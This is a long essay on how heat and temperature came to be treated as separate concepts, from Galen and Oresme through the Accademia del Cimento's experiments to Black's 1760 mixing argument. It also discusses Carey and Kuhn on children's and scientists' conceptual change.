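# How heat and temperature became two concepts, in the history of science and in children's learning

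## Heat, temperature and what it means to have one concept for both

Heat and temperature are different quantities in physics. Temperature is how hot a body is. Heat is energy that passes from one body to another because their temperatures differ. In everyday speech, people often use one word for the other, as when they complain of "the heat" on a day of 35 °C.

Around 1760 the Scottish chemist Joseph Black distinguished quantity of heat from temperature. In 1935 the historians of science Douglas McKie and Niels Heathcote claimed that nobody had done so before him. Since the early 1980s psychologists and science educators have asked whether children and students also begin with a single concept, and how they come to have two. The answer interests philosophers because it is not obvious how anyone could explain a distinction to a person whose concepts cannot express it. Some artificial intelligence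 researchers have recently asked a related question, whether people could learn the concepts that a trained AI system uses.

### The present definitions

Temperature does not depend on the size of a body, so half the water in a cup is as hot as all of it. When two bodies touch, energy passes as heat from the one at the higher temperature to the one at the lower until their temperatures are equal. In *Elementary Concepts and Fundamental Laws of the Theory of Heat*, the physicist Mário de Oliveira (2018) counts temperature among the subject's elementary concepts, which physicists do not define in terms of other concepts. A thermometer measures temperature without defining it, much as a pendulum measures time without defining it.

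Heat, in present usage, is energy passing from a hotter body to a colder one. What a body contains is internal energy, not heat. Internal energy is the energy of the motions of the body's particles and of the forces between them. Heating a body and doing work on it both raise its internal energy, so vigorous stirring slightly warms a pan of water even with no hotter body nearby. Nothing about the warmed water shows whether the energy arrived as heat or as work.

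Black and his contemporaries thought of heat as something a body contains, and many later authors write as if it were. The psychologist Susan Carey (1988), in *Conceptual Differences Between Children and Adults*, refers to the amount of heat in a cup of water. The strictly correct term is internal energy, but her argument depends only on the quantity increasing with the amount of water.

The heat capacity of a body is the quantity of heat needed to raise its temperature by one degree. Specific heat is the same thing per unit of mass, and it depends on the substance. If a body of mass m and specific heat c changes its temperature by ΔT, the heat it takes in or gives out is

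Q = mcΔT

The formula holds as long as the body does not melt, freeze, boil or condense, and c stays roughly constant over the temperature range. The calorie, an old unit of heat, is the amount that warms one gram of water by one degree Celsius, so c, the specific heat, is one calorie per gram per degree for water, or about 4,186 joules per kilogram per degree.

If a cup holding 0.25 kg of water at 90 °C and a bath holding 150 kg at 40 °C both cool to 20 °C, the cup gives up 0.25 × 4,186 × 70, or about 73,000 joules, and the bath gives up 150 × 4,186 × 20, or about 12.6 million joules. The bath starts much cooler but gives up about 170 times as much heat because it has 600 times the mass, although its temperature falls by only 20 degrees, compared with 70 for the cup.

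When the cup is poured into the bath instead, heat flows from the cup's water to the bath's because the cup's water is hotter, although the bath could give off far more heat. The mixture settles at about 40.08 °C. The two temperatures are enough to predict the direction of the flow, but predicting the final temperature also requires the masses and specific heats, so no single number for each body would let us predict both.

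Physicists mark this difference by calling temperature an intensive quantity and quantity of heat an extensive one. Extensive quantities add up, so two equal cups of water cooling through the same range give up twice as much heat as one. Intensive quantities don't, so in Carey's example, pouring a cup of water at 80 °F into a cup at 100 °F gives two cups at 90 °F, not 180 °F.

### One concept doing the work of two

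An undifferentiated concept combines two concepts that are later separated, so people who use it draw conclusions that belong to each without noticing the difference. For example, someone with a single notion of "how much heat there is" might say that a cup of scalding water has more heat than a warm bath, because the cup would burn his hand. He might also say that the bath would do more to warm a cold room, because it has much more heat in it. Both answers are sensible, but the first is about temperature and the second is about heat, and he takes them to be about the same quantity.

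Several other conditions look much like an undifferentiated concept from outside. The easiest to rule out is an ambiguous word. "Hot" can mean spicy or at a high temperature, but an English speaker has a separate concept for each and can say which she means. For a person who has not differentiated heat from temperature, the question "do you mean temperature or quantity of heat?" has no answer yet. Counting words therefore settles little, as Carey says explicitly, because a writer with one concept and a writer with two could both use a single word throughout a text.

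A person may also have both concepts and be wrong about a fact that connects them. Carey's example is the belief that a fixed amount of heat, added to a fixed mass of any substance, produces the same rise in temperature. Someone who believed this could use a thermometer reading to stand for quantity of heat, and his writing could look muddled to a modern reader. But a single experiment comparing mercury and water would correct his mistake, and he could state what he had learned in words he already had.

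Someone who doesn't distinguish heat from temperature may simply lack one of the two concepts, rather than having fused them. This is a plausible reading of the history. On de Oliveira's account, investigators between the middle of the seventeenth century and the middle of the eighteenth had only one concept connected with heat, the one the thermometer measured, and quantity of heat was added later. He borrows a comparison from McKie and Heathcote to show why quantity of heat was hard to think of. People easily understand "intensity of blue" but find "quantity of blue" close to meaningless, and heat was then considered a quality of bodies, as blue is. The comparison is helpful, though it seems to fit a missing concept better than a fused one, because a painter with no notion of quantity of blue has not merged it with intensity.

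An undifferentiated concept also differs from a vague one. "Warm" has no sharp lower limit, so two people may disagree over whether water at 33 °C is warm. They disagree only about where one quality begins, and a sharper boundary would settle the dispute, but it would not help the man with the cup and the bath. An undifferentiated concept also differs from a broad one. Carey gives the example of a two-year-old who does not distinguish collies from poodles. The child will learn to distinguish them and will still use "dog" for both. Heat and temperature have no such general term. They are magnitudes of different types, and in Carey's view a word covering both would have no meaning in present physics.

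The test of whether someone has one concept for both heat and temperature is whether they reach conflicting conclusions from the same notion. Because people often contradict themselves through inattention, the conflict must have a pattern, with some conclusions right for heat and others right for temperature, and the person must use the same notion to explain each one. Carey therefore holds that the only way to establish that someone has a single concept is to study the part it plays in their whole theory, as she and Marianne Wiser did in 1983 for a group of seventeenth-century experimenters in Florence.

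A confused concept can work well for a long time. After reading the Florentine study, the computer scientist John McCarthy (1983) wrote to Carey that he was interested in "how far one can go with a confused concept" and in what symptoms reveal the confusion. He thought that all concepts outside mathematics were somewhat confused, so intelligent programs would have to use such concepts and amend them when the confusion came to light. With heat, it is fairly clear why the symptoms are rare. Among bodies of the same substance and about the same mass, the hotter one also has more heat to give, so a person who compares only such bodies will never go wrong.

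### Kuhn on speed

The model for this kind of diagnosis is an argument about speed. In *A Function for Thought Experiments* (1964), the historian and philosopher of science Thomas Kuhn argued that Aristotle had a single concept of speed where later physics has two. Average speed is the distance covered divided by the time taken, and instantaneous speed is how fast a body is moving at a given moment. When Aristotle explicitly explained "quicker", he compared whole journeys, saying that the quicker body covers more ground in the same time, or the same ground in less time. Yet he also spoke of bodies that move faster toward the end of their motion than at the start, which concerns speed along the way.

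Kuhn compared this with the work of the Swiss psychologist Jean Piaget, who had shown children pairs of toy cars and asked which went faster. Children at an in-between age usually chose the car that reached the goal first or led for most of the run, even when they agreed that the other had covered more ground in the same time. But if a car started very late and had to rush to draw level at the finish, a child might call it faster because it was visibly moving fast. So children applied the word "faster" in two ways, which conflicted in some experiments.

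Kuhn found the adult counterpart in Galileo's *Dialogue* of 1632, where a speaker asks his companions to imagine two bodies released from the same height, one falling straight down and the other sliding without friction down a slope, and to say which is faster. The difficulty is easier to see with modern figures. If the drop is 4.9 m and the slope is 9.8 m long, the falling body lands after 1 second and the sliding body reaches the bottom after 2.

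The falling body seems faster, since it covers its 4.9 m in 1 second while the slider needs 1.41 seconds for its first 4.9 m. But the slider covers twice the distance in twice the time, and both reach the bottom moving at 9.8 m per second, so they seem equally fast. Over the last 4.9 m of the slope, the slider takes only 0.59 seconds, which makes it the faster of the two. These statements contradict one another if "faster" has a single meaning, but all of them are true if one distinguishes average from instantaneous speed and names the stretch of path. Carey, like Kuhn, credits Galileo with separating the two kinds of speed.

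Kuhn thought Aristotle's concept of speed failed because it did not fit a world in which bodies speed up and slow down, not because it was self-contradictory in the way "square circle" is. In a world where every body moved at a constant speed, average and instantaneous speed would always agree, and the concept would never lead to a contradiction. This let Kuhn explain how a thought experiment can teach someone about nature without new observations. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thought Experiments* quotes his view that such experiments reveal a failure of expectations and also suggest how to revise them. Galileo's companions already knew how falling bodies behave, but the imagined case made them apply their one concept in two ways at once.

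The argument applies fairly easily to heat. If all objects had the same mass and were made of the same substance, and that substance never melted or boiled, temperature and quantity of heat would rise and fall together, and one concept would be enough.

The comparison with children is more disputed, though Kuhn took it seriously. In the preface to *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962) he names Piaget's book on children's notions of movement and speed as particularly important to him, and he later said that Piaget's interviews with children had taught him something about how to question dead scientists. Greiffenhagen and Sherman (2008), in *Kuhn and conceptual change*, object that science educators have made far too much of this connection. Kuhn's revolutions happen to scientific communities, often over generations. Copernicus thought he was making a small repair to the old astronomy,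 and his theory won few converts for almost a century after his death. In Piaget's scheme each stage can do everything the previous one could, whereas for Kuhn a new theory may fail to explain things that the old one explained. Greiffenhagen and Sherman also doubt that a child's common sense is a theory at all, or that it competes with physics.

These are good reasons not to expect a classroom to repeat the history of science, but they do less to undermine the claim that Aristotle or a child has a single concept where we have two. An investigator can look in Aristotle's texts to determine whether his "faster" yielded conflicting answers, and can study a child to determine whether the child's does. Neither requires assuming that the two changed their minds in the same way or for the same reasons.

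### Local incommensurability

If someone holds one concept for both heat and temperature, learning the difference is more than picking up a fact. Carey (2000), in *Science Education as Conceptual Change*, distinguishes belief revision, in which a person changes her mind about something she could already state, from conceptual change, in which the concepts themselves change. One form of conceptual change is splitting one concept into two. Another is merging two concepts into one, as Galileo did when he gave up Aristotle's distinction between natural and violent motion. A concept can also change type, as weight did when Newton made it a relation between bodies rather than a property of one body.

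Kuhn called the more severe cases incommensurability. In a passage that Greiffenhagen and Sherman quote, he says the idea came to him from sentences in old scientific books that looked like nonsense. Historians had put these down to the author's confusion, but Kuhn found that they made sense once he recovered older meanings for a few of the words. Two theories are incommensurable when the central terms of one cannot be translated into the language of the other. Kuhn's version is local, meaning that it affects only a small group of linked terms. The rest of the vocabulary keeps its meaning, so the two sides can usually work out what the other is talking about. In 1962 the philosopher Paul Feyerabend held a more radical view, that every term takes its meaning from the surrounding theory, so a change of theory changes the meaning of every term.

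On Carey's account, a new distinction creates local incommensurability when the older undivided concept has no role in the later theory and other concepts linked to it have changed at the same time. A child who learns to tell collies from poodles, by contrast, can still say everything she said before. Suppose an old text uses "degree of heat" throughout, and a modern editor replaces it with "temperature" in some sentences and "quantity of heat" in others. Each sentence may now refer to the right thing, but the author's reasoning from one sentence to the next is lost, because it relied on the term staying the same. Kuhn later based his case against translation on losses of this kind.

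Translating a term means replacing it with words from one's own language that refer to the same things and support the same inferences. A person can learn a term even if their own language has no equivalent, by learning to use it and the terms linked to it as its speakers do.

Historians can therefore understand a theory that they cannot translate, and can teach it to others, usually with a long gloss before the text. Carey thinks psychologists are in the same position with children. The clearest historical examples include words with no counterpart in modern chemistry, such as "phlogiston", the substance that chemists once believed burning things gave off. She concedes that her case is weaker because she knew of no word like that in children's speech. She answers that a theory can be incommensurable with ours without such words. The Florentines' account of heat had none, and she takes it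 to be incommensurable with the theory that came after Black. All its words are familiar, which makes the difference in meaning easy to miss.

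## Degrees of heat up to 1700

### Degrees before thermometers

Physicians graded heat for well over a thousand years before anyone could measure it. Buyse, in *Heat*, describes how the Greek physician Galen, in the second century AD, linked the four humours, the fluids whose balance was thought to determine health, to four qualities: hot, cold, moist and dry. Galen also graded drugs by how strongly they heated or cooled a patient, with four degrees on each side of a neutral point. A drug hot in the first degree warmed the patient too little to notice, and one hot in the fourth degree burned. Opium was cold in the fourth degree. Galen proposed a mixture of equal amounts of boiling water and ice as the neutral point. Equal weights would settle at about 10 °C, which most people would call cold, because melting ice absorbs so much heat.

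Galen's degrees were ranks, so a drug in the fourth degree was not twice as hot as one in the second. Nobody can feel heat in a dried root, so physicians judged its heat by its effect on the person who swallowed it, which depended on the dose as well as the drug.

Medieval university philosophers, the scholastics, came closer to the modern distinction between heat and temperature. They treated heat as a real quality of bodies, and some of them asked how a quality can be stronger in one body than in another. Around 1350 the French philosopher Nicole Oresme answered with a diagram in which a horizontal line represented the body and a vertical line above each point showed the intensity of the quality there. He took the area of the figure as the quantity of the quality. A rod 2 feet long and hot to degree 6 throughout has a quantity of heat of 12. A rod 4 feet long and hot to degree 3 throughout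 has the same quantity of heat at half the intensity.

This is a real distinction between an intensive and an extensive quantity. If two equal rods lie end to end, the area doubles and the height stays the same. The distinction also makes sense of "quantity of blue", which McKie and Heathcote thought close to meaningless, since Oresme's method works for colour as well as heat.

Because the scheme was so general, it anticipated less of the physics than it might seem to. Its quantity of heat depended only on intensity and size, so a foot of mercury and a foot of water at the same degree had to contain the same heat, and substances could not differ in heat capacity. Oresme's quantity was also not something that one body loses and another gains. He and his contemporaries worked out imaginary cases. Their distinction between intensity and quantity had the logical form of the modern one between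 temperature and heat, but they had no instrument for measuring degrees and so could not test whether it was needed to describe real bodies.

### The first thermometers

The thermometer came partly out of Galen's medicine. According to *The origins of the treatment of uncertainty in clinical medicine*, Santorio Santorio, a physician trained at Padua, objected that Galen told doctors to match the treatment to the severity of a disease but left severity to guesswork. Santorio therefore built instruments to measure weight, pulse and heat. In *An Interactive Annotated World Bibliography of Printed and Digital Works*, Garrison, Morton and Norman say that his 1612 commentary on Galen contains the first printed mention of the air thermometer, and they credit him with adding a scale to an existing device. Others have credited Galileo, Robert Fludd or Cornelis Drebbel with the invention, but Buyse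 thinks it more correct to credit the scientific activity around Padua in about 1610 than any one man.

An air thermometer is a glass bulb with a long stem whose open end stands in a vessel of water. When the bulb warms, the air in it expands and pushes the water down the stem, and when the bulb cools, the water rises. The instrument let an observer compare how hot two bodies were without relying on touch, which Galileo had reason to distrust. In *The Assayer* (1623) he argued that hotness is a sensation in us, caused by tiny moving particles that enter the skin, and the same object can feel hot to one person and cold to another.

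Because the stem was open, a change in the weather could move the water as much as a change in heat. Nobody understood this defect until the 1640s, when experimenters learned that atmospheric pressure varies. Historians have consistently assumed that Santorio's readings were unreliable for this reason. *The Weight of the Air* (Bigotti, 2018) sets out to reconsider that assumption.

Sealing the tube removed the problem. Ferdinand II, the Medici Grand Duke of Tuscany, had sealed thermometers around the middle of the century, and *Vehicles of Knowledge* (Giannini, 2024) follows them between Florence, Warsaw and Paris from 1654 to 1660. The fullest description of them is in the Accademia del Cimento's *Essays of Natural Experiments Made in the Academy Del Cimento*. The Accademia, a group of experimenters, met under the protection of Ferdinand's brother, Prince Leopold, from 1657 to 1667. Its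 secretary, Lorenzo Magalotti, published the *Essays* in Italian in 1667, and Richard Waller, a fellow of the Royal Society, translated them into English in 1684.

The glassblower made a ball with a narrow neck, filled it with spirit of wine (alcohol), marked the neck with beads of enamel and closed the end in a flame. He chose the proportions so that snow or ice brought the liquid no lower than 20 degrees and the strongest midsummer sun raised it no higher than 80. A smaller version had 50 degrees and a larger one 300. The academicians preferred spirit to water because it responds sooner to small changes in heat and leaves no sediment on the glass.

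A Florentine degree was thus a division of one particular tube. In an ordinary hard winter, the 50-degree instrument read about 11 or 12 and the 100-degree instrument about 16 or 17. In the midsummer sun, they read about 40 and 80. The Grand Duke's glassblower used to say that he could make any number of 50-degree thermometers that agreed with each other, but not 100-degree ones, let alone 300-degree ones, where the smallest error in the glass showed.

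According to Fenby's *Heat* (1987), Robert Boyle, Christiaan Huygens and the Royal Society each called in the 1660s for thermometers that people in different places could compare. In 1665 Robert Hooke proposed a scale that started from the freezing point of water, with each degree marking a change of one thousandth in the volume of the spirit. In the 1690s Edmond Halley and Guillaume Amontons independently reported that water always boils at the same point, though some people still doubted it. At the time, people usually called what thermometers measured "the degree of heat" or "of cold" rather than "temperature".

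### What the Accademia did with cold

Water expands when it freezes, and the academicians had seen it burst balls of glass, silver and brass. To learn how the change happened, they filled a glass ball, about 2.8 inches across with a neck 34 inches long, with water up to a sixth of the neck, and set the ball in crushed ice and salt. The water level gave a small, quick jump, fell steadily, stopped, rose slowly, and then shot up faster than the eye could follow. They built a second ball with a longer neck and found that each change came at the same mark every time. They also stood a 400-degree thermometer in the ice beside the ball and timed the stages with a pendulum that made 65 swings a minute.

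The first freezing of spring water gave these figures:

| Stage | Water level in the neck | Thermometer in the ice | Swings since immersion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before immersion | 142 | 139 | |
| First jump | 143½ | 133 | 23 |
| Fall | 120 | 69 | 255 |
| Rest | 120 | 49 | 330 |
| Slow rise | 130 | 33 | 462 |
| Sudden spring | 166 | 33 | |

In one trial they lifted the ball out just before the level reached the mark where the spring began. The water was still entirely liquid. A moment later it suddenly turned opaque, and the level leapt up the neck. The ice was soft at first, like sherbet. Water shrinks as it cools to about 4 °C and then expands, which explains the fall, the rest and the slow rise. The spring probably occurred when water that had cooled below its freezing point while still liquid suddenly froze. Boyle could not confirm that water is densest slightly above freezing, and Hooke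 refused to believe it.

The academicians correctly attributed the first jump to the glass, which shrinks before the cold reaches the water inside. To check this, they floated small hollow glass beads in a globe of water, balanced so that a little warmth would sink them. When they brought a pan of hot water up to the globe, the level in the neck dropped at once, but the beads did not move until the level began to rise again. The water's density had therefore not yet changed when the level dropped, so the vessel must have expanded. As further evidence, they showed that a brass ring that fitted a cylinder exactly when cold hung loose on it after a short time in the fire.

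They also froze the same liquid twice in a row, and the second freezing usually took longer. Rose-water reached its spring after 745 seconds the first time and 1,257 seconds the second, in the same ice and salt. With fresh ice and salt, a second freezing of orange-flower water took 907 seconds, compared with 880 for the first. They concluded that the second freezing was slower because the old ice had been weakened by dissolving into the salt, not because the liquid had become harder to freeze.

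In another trial, the academicians placed a concave mirror in front of 500 pounds of ice and put a 400-degree thermometer at the mirror's focus. The historian Howard Hotson, in the University of Oxford's *An experiment in the Accademia del Cimento*, explains that they wanted to learn whether cold travels in rays that a mirror can gather, as it gathers the sun's rays. He adds that the thermometer had so many degrees in order to show tiny changes, not to cover a wide range. The spirit began to fall immediately. But the ice was close enough to chill the thermometer directly, so they covered the mirror, and the spirit began to rise. They still did not claim to be certain, because they had not done all the trials needed to rule out another cause.

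The result was probably genuine, and it can be explained without rays of cold. The thermometer, like any body, radiates heat to its surroundings and absorbs heat from them. A mirror facing ice reflects less heat to its focus than it would if it faced the warm room, so the thermometer there cools. When the academicians covered the mirror, the thermometer faced a room-temperature cover instead of the reflected ice.

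They also tried to weigh heat. They put two steel wires of equal weight in a fine balance, one hot and one cold, and the hot wire seemed lighter. When they held a glowing coal near the cold wire, the two soon balanced. A coal held above an empty pan made the pan rise, and a coal below it made the pan sink. Some members could not see how heating alone could change a metal's weight, and some rightly suspected the pressure of the air, since warm air rises and drags on the pans. Fenby says that the academicians believed heat was a substance and were looking for its mass, and that Count Rumford was still making such weighings almost 150 years later, with equally ambiguous results.

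The academicians also tested whether cold is a substance. Some philosophers held that bodies cool because atoms of cold enter them, just as bodies warm because atoms of fire enter them. The academicians sealed two thin-necked glass vials, left one in ice and the other in hot water, and then broke off the necks under water. Air bubbled out of the hot vial, as if something had entered and overfilled it, but the cold vial sucked water in. This seemed to count against atoms of cold, which should have overfilled the cold vial too, though the academicians allowed that what was already inside might have condensed. We now explain both results by the expansion and contraction of the air.

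### Sources and recipients

In *When Heat and Temperature Were One* (1983), Wiser and Carey argued that the academicians, who called themselves the Experimenters, had a single concept where we have two, heat and temperature. Wiser and Carey based this argument on what they called the source-recipient model, their reconstruction of how the group thought heat and cold work.

A source is a body that is hot or cold in its own right, such as a fire, the sun or a mass of ice. Its strength is its degree of heat or cold, and it acts on nearby bodies, the recipients. A recipient passively takes in the heat or cold that reaches it, and then warms, swells, melts or freezes. How much it changes shows how strong the source is. A thermometer is also a recipient, and the height of its liquid shows the strength of the source acting on it.

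In this picture, cold has the same standing as heat. Ice chills a glass ball of water by sending out cold, which penetrates the glass and contracts the water, not by taking heat from the ball. If ice gives off cold, it makes sense to ask whether a mirror can focus it. The picture also fits the rose-water trials, in which the academicians attributed slower freezing to a weaker source.

When hot iron goes into cold water, a modern physicist tracks what happens to both bodies. In the source-recipient picture, only the change in the recipient matters. One measure of strength seems to be enough, because there is no need to ask how much the source has lost or why the process stops where it does. A bonfire is "stronger" than a candle because it warms a cold room faster, and red-hot iron is "stronger" than warm iron because it pushes a thermometer higher, although the first pair differs mainly in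 how much heat is given out and the second mainly in temperature.

In Carey's summary of the evidence, the Florentine concept had both causal strength, which belongs to our heat, and intensity, which belongs to our temperature. Unlike Black, the group did not measure the two separately or look for relations between them. They used one variable, the degree of heat, when they related heat to mechanical effects such as expansion. A modern reader can see from the context that it sometimes refers to temperature and sometimes to amount of heat.

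Several results in the *Essays* fit the picture badly, because there was no hot or cold source to cause the heating or cooling. Oil of vitriol (sulphuric acid) mixed with water became so hot that the experimenters could hardly hold the glass, although neither liquid had been hot. Nitre chilled the water it dissolved in. Sal ammoniac (ammonium chloride) in oil of vitriol smoked and frothed up to 25 times its original bulk while a thermometer in the mixture fell quickly. The academicians called these effects remarkable but did not explain them.

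In another trial, the academicians packed a lead vessel with powdered ice around a thermometer, which stood at 13½ degrees, and plunged the vessel into a cauldron of boiling water. They were testing the old doctrine of antiperistasis, which held that a quality grows stronger when its opposite surrounds it, so they watched for the thermometer to fall. It did not move. This refuted the doctrine, but the boiling water should have made the thermometer rise. When they put hot water in the vessel and plunged it into iced water, the thermometer fell readily. They explained the difference by saying that liquid water lets the outside quality through more easily than ice does. They had no reason to suspect that the ice was taking in heat without getting hotter.

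In the rose-water figures, the intensity of the cold conflicts more directly with its freezing power. After about 350 seconds, the thermometer in the ice stood at 50 degrees in the first freezing and at 39 in the second. By the thermometer the old mixture was colder, yet the academicians called it weaker because it took far longer to freeze the water. They had already decided not to trust those thermometer readings, because the crushed ice set hard and did not touch the glass evenly. They were probably right, but this also allowed them to attribute such a conflict to bad contact.

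### Evidence against the reading

According to the preface to the *Essays*, any speculation in the book should be treated as the opinion of a single member, which is one reason for caution about ascribing a theory to the Accademia at all. The members certainly disagreed about cold. The *Essays* discuss whether it is something positive with its own seat in nature or just the absence of heat, and the experiment with the two vials favours absence. A member who took that view did not believe that ice sends out cold. This disagreement weakens the reconstruction as a statement of the group's beliefs. It weakens the claim about the concept less, because members who disagreed about what heat and cold were could still have measured both by the same single degree.

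Fenby describes experiments of 1667 that the *Essays* left out, and calls them the first calorimetric measurements of heat he knows of. To find "the degree of heat that keeps tin melted", the academicians dropped molten tin into water and measured how far the water warmed. They did much the same with iron hot enough to set fire to sulphur. They also dissolved tin filings in nitric acid, in a jar standing in a larger jar of water, and noted how much the outer water warmed. Later experimenters measured heat in the same way, by how much it warms water, so at first sight these trials suggest that the academicians had a notion of quantity of heat.

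Their own description of what they were measuring suggests the opposite. The degree of heat that keeps tin melted is a temperature, but the warming of the water measures an amount of heat. If 100 g of tin, just melted at 232 °C, goes into a kilogram of water at 15 °C, the water warms by about 2.6 °C. With 200 g of tin it warms by about 5.1 °C, although the tin is no hotter. More than half of the warming comes from heat that the tin gives out as it solidifies. By this method a larger piece of tin would have a higher degree of heat. The method could fairly rank equal weights of tin, but it could not fairly compare tin with iron. They used an amount of heat to find a degree of heat without seeing a problem, as we would expect if they had one concept for both.

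Their remark about a thermometer in sunlight is harder to accommodate. The spirit climbs for a while and then stays put, although the sun goes on shining. The academicians explained that the thermometer was by then "getting just as much heat as is escaping". Fenby sees in this an early allusion to the principle that heat is conserved. The explanation is at least inconsistent with the idea that the thermometer passively receives heat, because the thermometer gives off heat while it takes heat in. At least one of the academicians could evidently think of heat as a quantity passing through a body whose degree stayed the same.

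So Wiser and Carey's reading seems too strong if it means that no academician could have formed the thought, especially since the scholastics had drawn their distinction three centuries earlier. The reading is more plausible as a claim about the concept the group worked with. The remark explained a single observation, and the academicians did not go on to measure how much heat a body takes in for each degree it gains. No heading in the contents of the *Essays* describes an experiment of that kind.

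## How mixing experiments separated heat from temperature, 1720s to 1760s

Thermometers improved much in the half-century after the Accademia del Cimento stopped meeting. Daniel Gabriel Fahrenheit, an instrument maker, began selling mercury thermometers in 1717, and according to Fenby these and their imitations soon became the most widely used kind. With a reliable thermometer, anyone could find that metal, stone, wood, cork, feathers and water all come to the same reading after a day together in a room with no fire or sunlight, even though the metal feels colder than the feathers. Black, in *Lectures on the Elements of Chemistry* (1803), credited this discovery entirely to the thermometer and called the final state the equilibrium of heat. The discovery raised the question, which the Florentine experiments had not, of whether different kinds of bodies that give the same reading also hold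 the same amount of heat.

### Heat by volume and heat by weight

Herman Boerhaave, who taught medicine and chemistry at Leiden and wrote the textbook that Black later recommended to his students, regarded heat as a substance, fire, that spreads through all bodies. He held that once bodies give the same thermometer reading, equal volumes of them contain equal quantities of heat, whatever they are made of. The Dutch physicist Petrus van Musschenbroek agreed, and said that a cubic foot of gold, a cubic foot of air and a cubic foot of feathers contain the same quantity of fire. Both men's reason was that a thermometer shows the same degree in each.

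On this view, a thermometer measures how densely fire is packed into a body. Musschenbroek's example of gold and air is badly wrong. Warming a cubic foot of gold by 1 °C takes about 70,000 joules, while a cubic foot of air takes about 34.

Another common rule, which Black describes as the usual supposition before his own work, was that the heat needed to warm different bodies by the same number of degrees is proportional to their quantity of matter, which in practice meant their weight. Two pounds of water do need twice as much heat as one pound, and it seemed natural to extend this to different substances. Mercury is about 13.6 times as dense as water, so by this rule a cup of mercury should need about 13.6 times as much heat as a cup of water to warm by one degree.

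### Fahrenheit's mercury and water

Mixing two liquids at different temperatures can test both rules. In the 1720s, at Boerhaave's request, Fahrenheit mixed hot water with cold, and then shook together water and mercury at different temperatures. Equal volumes of hot and cold water settled midway between the two starting temperatures. Mercury, whether he added it hot to cold water or cold to hot water, changed the water's temperature only as much as two-thirds of its volume of water would have. He needed three volumes of mercury to two of water to reach the midpoint.

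Black illustrated this using round numbers, with water at 100 degrees and an equal volume of mercury at 150. Fahrenheit did not report these readings. Black chose the temperatures and calculated the result of mixing them from the ratio of three to two.

If heat is distributed by weight, hot mercury mixed with an equal volume of cooler water counts 13.6 times as much as the water, and the mixture should end up close to the mercury's starting temperature. If heat is distributed by volume, the two liquids count equally, and the mixture should settle halfway between their starting temperatures. Modern values give a different result from either rule, because warming a litre of mercury by one degree takes only about 45 per cent of the heat that a litre of water needs.

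| Basis of the calculation | Final temperature | Water gains | Mercury loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heat in proportion to weight | about 147 | 47 | 3 |
| Heat in proportion to volume | 125 | 25 | 25 |
| Fahrenheit's ratio, in Black's example | 120 | 20 | 30 |
| Present values | about 116 | 16 | 34 |

Fahrenheit's ratio overstated how much heat mercury holds. He should have needed about 2.2 measures of mercury to one of water to reach the midpoint, but he reported 1.5. It is unclear why. The physician Adair Crawford, who made many such measurements in the 1770s and 1780s, complained that the same experiment could give quite different results if the room's temperature, the mixing time or the shape of the vessel changed. Fahrenheit's error does not weaken the argument Black built on his result, because the correct figure is even further from both old rules.

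Boerhaave concluded from the result that heat was distributed by volume, not by weight. Black found this "very surprising", since the same experiment also contradicts the rule of volume. If equal volumes of mercury and water held equal heat at equal readings, they would have settled at 125 without a third measure of mercury. Boerhaave's choice is easier to understand if he thought that heat had to follow either weight or volume, because the observed 120 is 5 degrees from the volume prediction and 27 from the weight prediction.

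### Martine's fire and cold air

In essays published between 1738 and 1740, the Scottish doctor George Martine tested the rule of weight by a different method, comparing how fast liquids heat and cool. He put equal volumes of water and mercury into similar glass vessels, stood a delicate thermometer in each, and set them at the same distance from a good fire. If mercury needed 13 or 14 times as much heat as water, it should have taken 13 or 14 times as long to warm. Instead, in repeated trials, it warmed almost twice as fast. Martine then brought both liquids to the same temperature and put them in a stream of cold air, where the mercury also cooled much faster.

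He then tried oil, spirit of wine and brandy, which also contradicted what he called the common theory. He did not explain the results by saying that the liquids need different amounts of heat. In the passage Fenby quotes, Martine says that water is about twice as slow as mercury in acquiring or losing "a given quantity of heat". He had measured the time each liquid took to change by a given number of degrees. If the fire heated both vessels equally, the two liquids acquired the same quantity of heat in the same time, and differed only in how many degrees they rose. Martine could not describe the results this way, because he used "quantity of heat" to mean the change in the thermometer reading.

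### Black's inference of 1760

Black was professor at Glasgow and had been giving his chemistry course for about three years when he saw another way to interpret Fahrenheit's result. He was already teaching that melting ice absorbs a great deal of heat without getting any warmer. Knowing one case in which thermometer readings did not show how much heat had been added may have helped him recognize another in Fahrenheit's result.

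Black's argument begins with water alone. When equal amounts of water at 100 and 150 degrees settle at 125, the hot water has cooled by 25 degrees and the cold water has warmed by 25. Black needed each degree on the thermometer to stand for the same amount of heat in a given body of water, at least over the range he was using. The biographical article *Black, Joseph* says that his earliest experiments on heat, in 1760, were meant to check this. He mixed hot and cold water in various amounts, compared the readings with the calculated averages, and decided that mercury expands evenly enough for the thermometer to be trusted. The English mathematician Brook Taylor, the Swiss natural philosopher Jean-André Deluc and Crawford all made similar checks.

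A check of this kind tests two assumptions together, that mercury expands evenly and that water takes in the same heat for each degree, so it would miss errors that cancelled out. Both errors are small, however. The heat that water needs per degree varies by only about 1 per cent between freezing and boiling.

Georg Wilhelm Richmann, a physicist in St Petersburg, had already worked out the general rule for unequal amounts of one liquid in the late 1740s. If masses m₁ and m₂ start at temperatures t₁ and t₂, the mixture settles at

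t = (m₁t₁ + m₂t₂) / (m₁ + m₂)

By Richmann's rule, three pounds of water at 100 degrees mixed with one pound at 150 settle at 112.5 degrees. The rule multiplies degrees by mass, so it already contains a quantity that, unlike the thermometer reading, grows with the size of the body. But it does not cover how two different liquids compare.

Black then replaced the warm water with warm mercury. The mercury cooled from 150 to 120 degrees and the water warmed from 100 to 120. Black's argument depends on his claim that the heat the water gained is "the very same quantity which the quicksilver has lost". If so, the same quantity of heat changes the temperature of mercury by 30 degrees and that of an equal volume of water by only 20. Mercury must then need less heat than water to warm by one degree, in this example two-thirds as much. Black said that mercury has less capacity for the matter of heat.

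Thermometer readings alone cannot show that the heat lost equals the heat gained. Someone who measured heat in degrees would say that the mercury lost 30, the water gained 20, and 10 went missing, and could reasonably guess that the missing 10 escaped into the vessel or the air. Black's second case makes that guess hard to maintain. If the water starts at 150 and the mercury at 100, the mixture settles at 130. The water has lost 20 degrees and the mercury has gained 30, so by the same count 10 degrees have come from nowhere. Losses to a cooler room could only pull the mixture below the midpoint of 125, not above it. Anyone counting in degrees would have to believe that heat disappears when the mercury is hotter and appears when the water is. Black does not state this consequence, but it seems to be the main reason why reversing the experiment strengthens his case.

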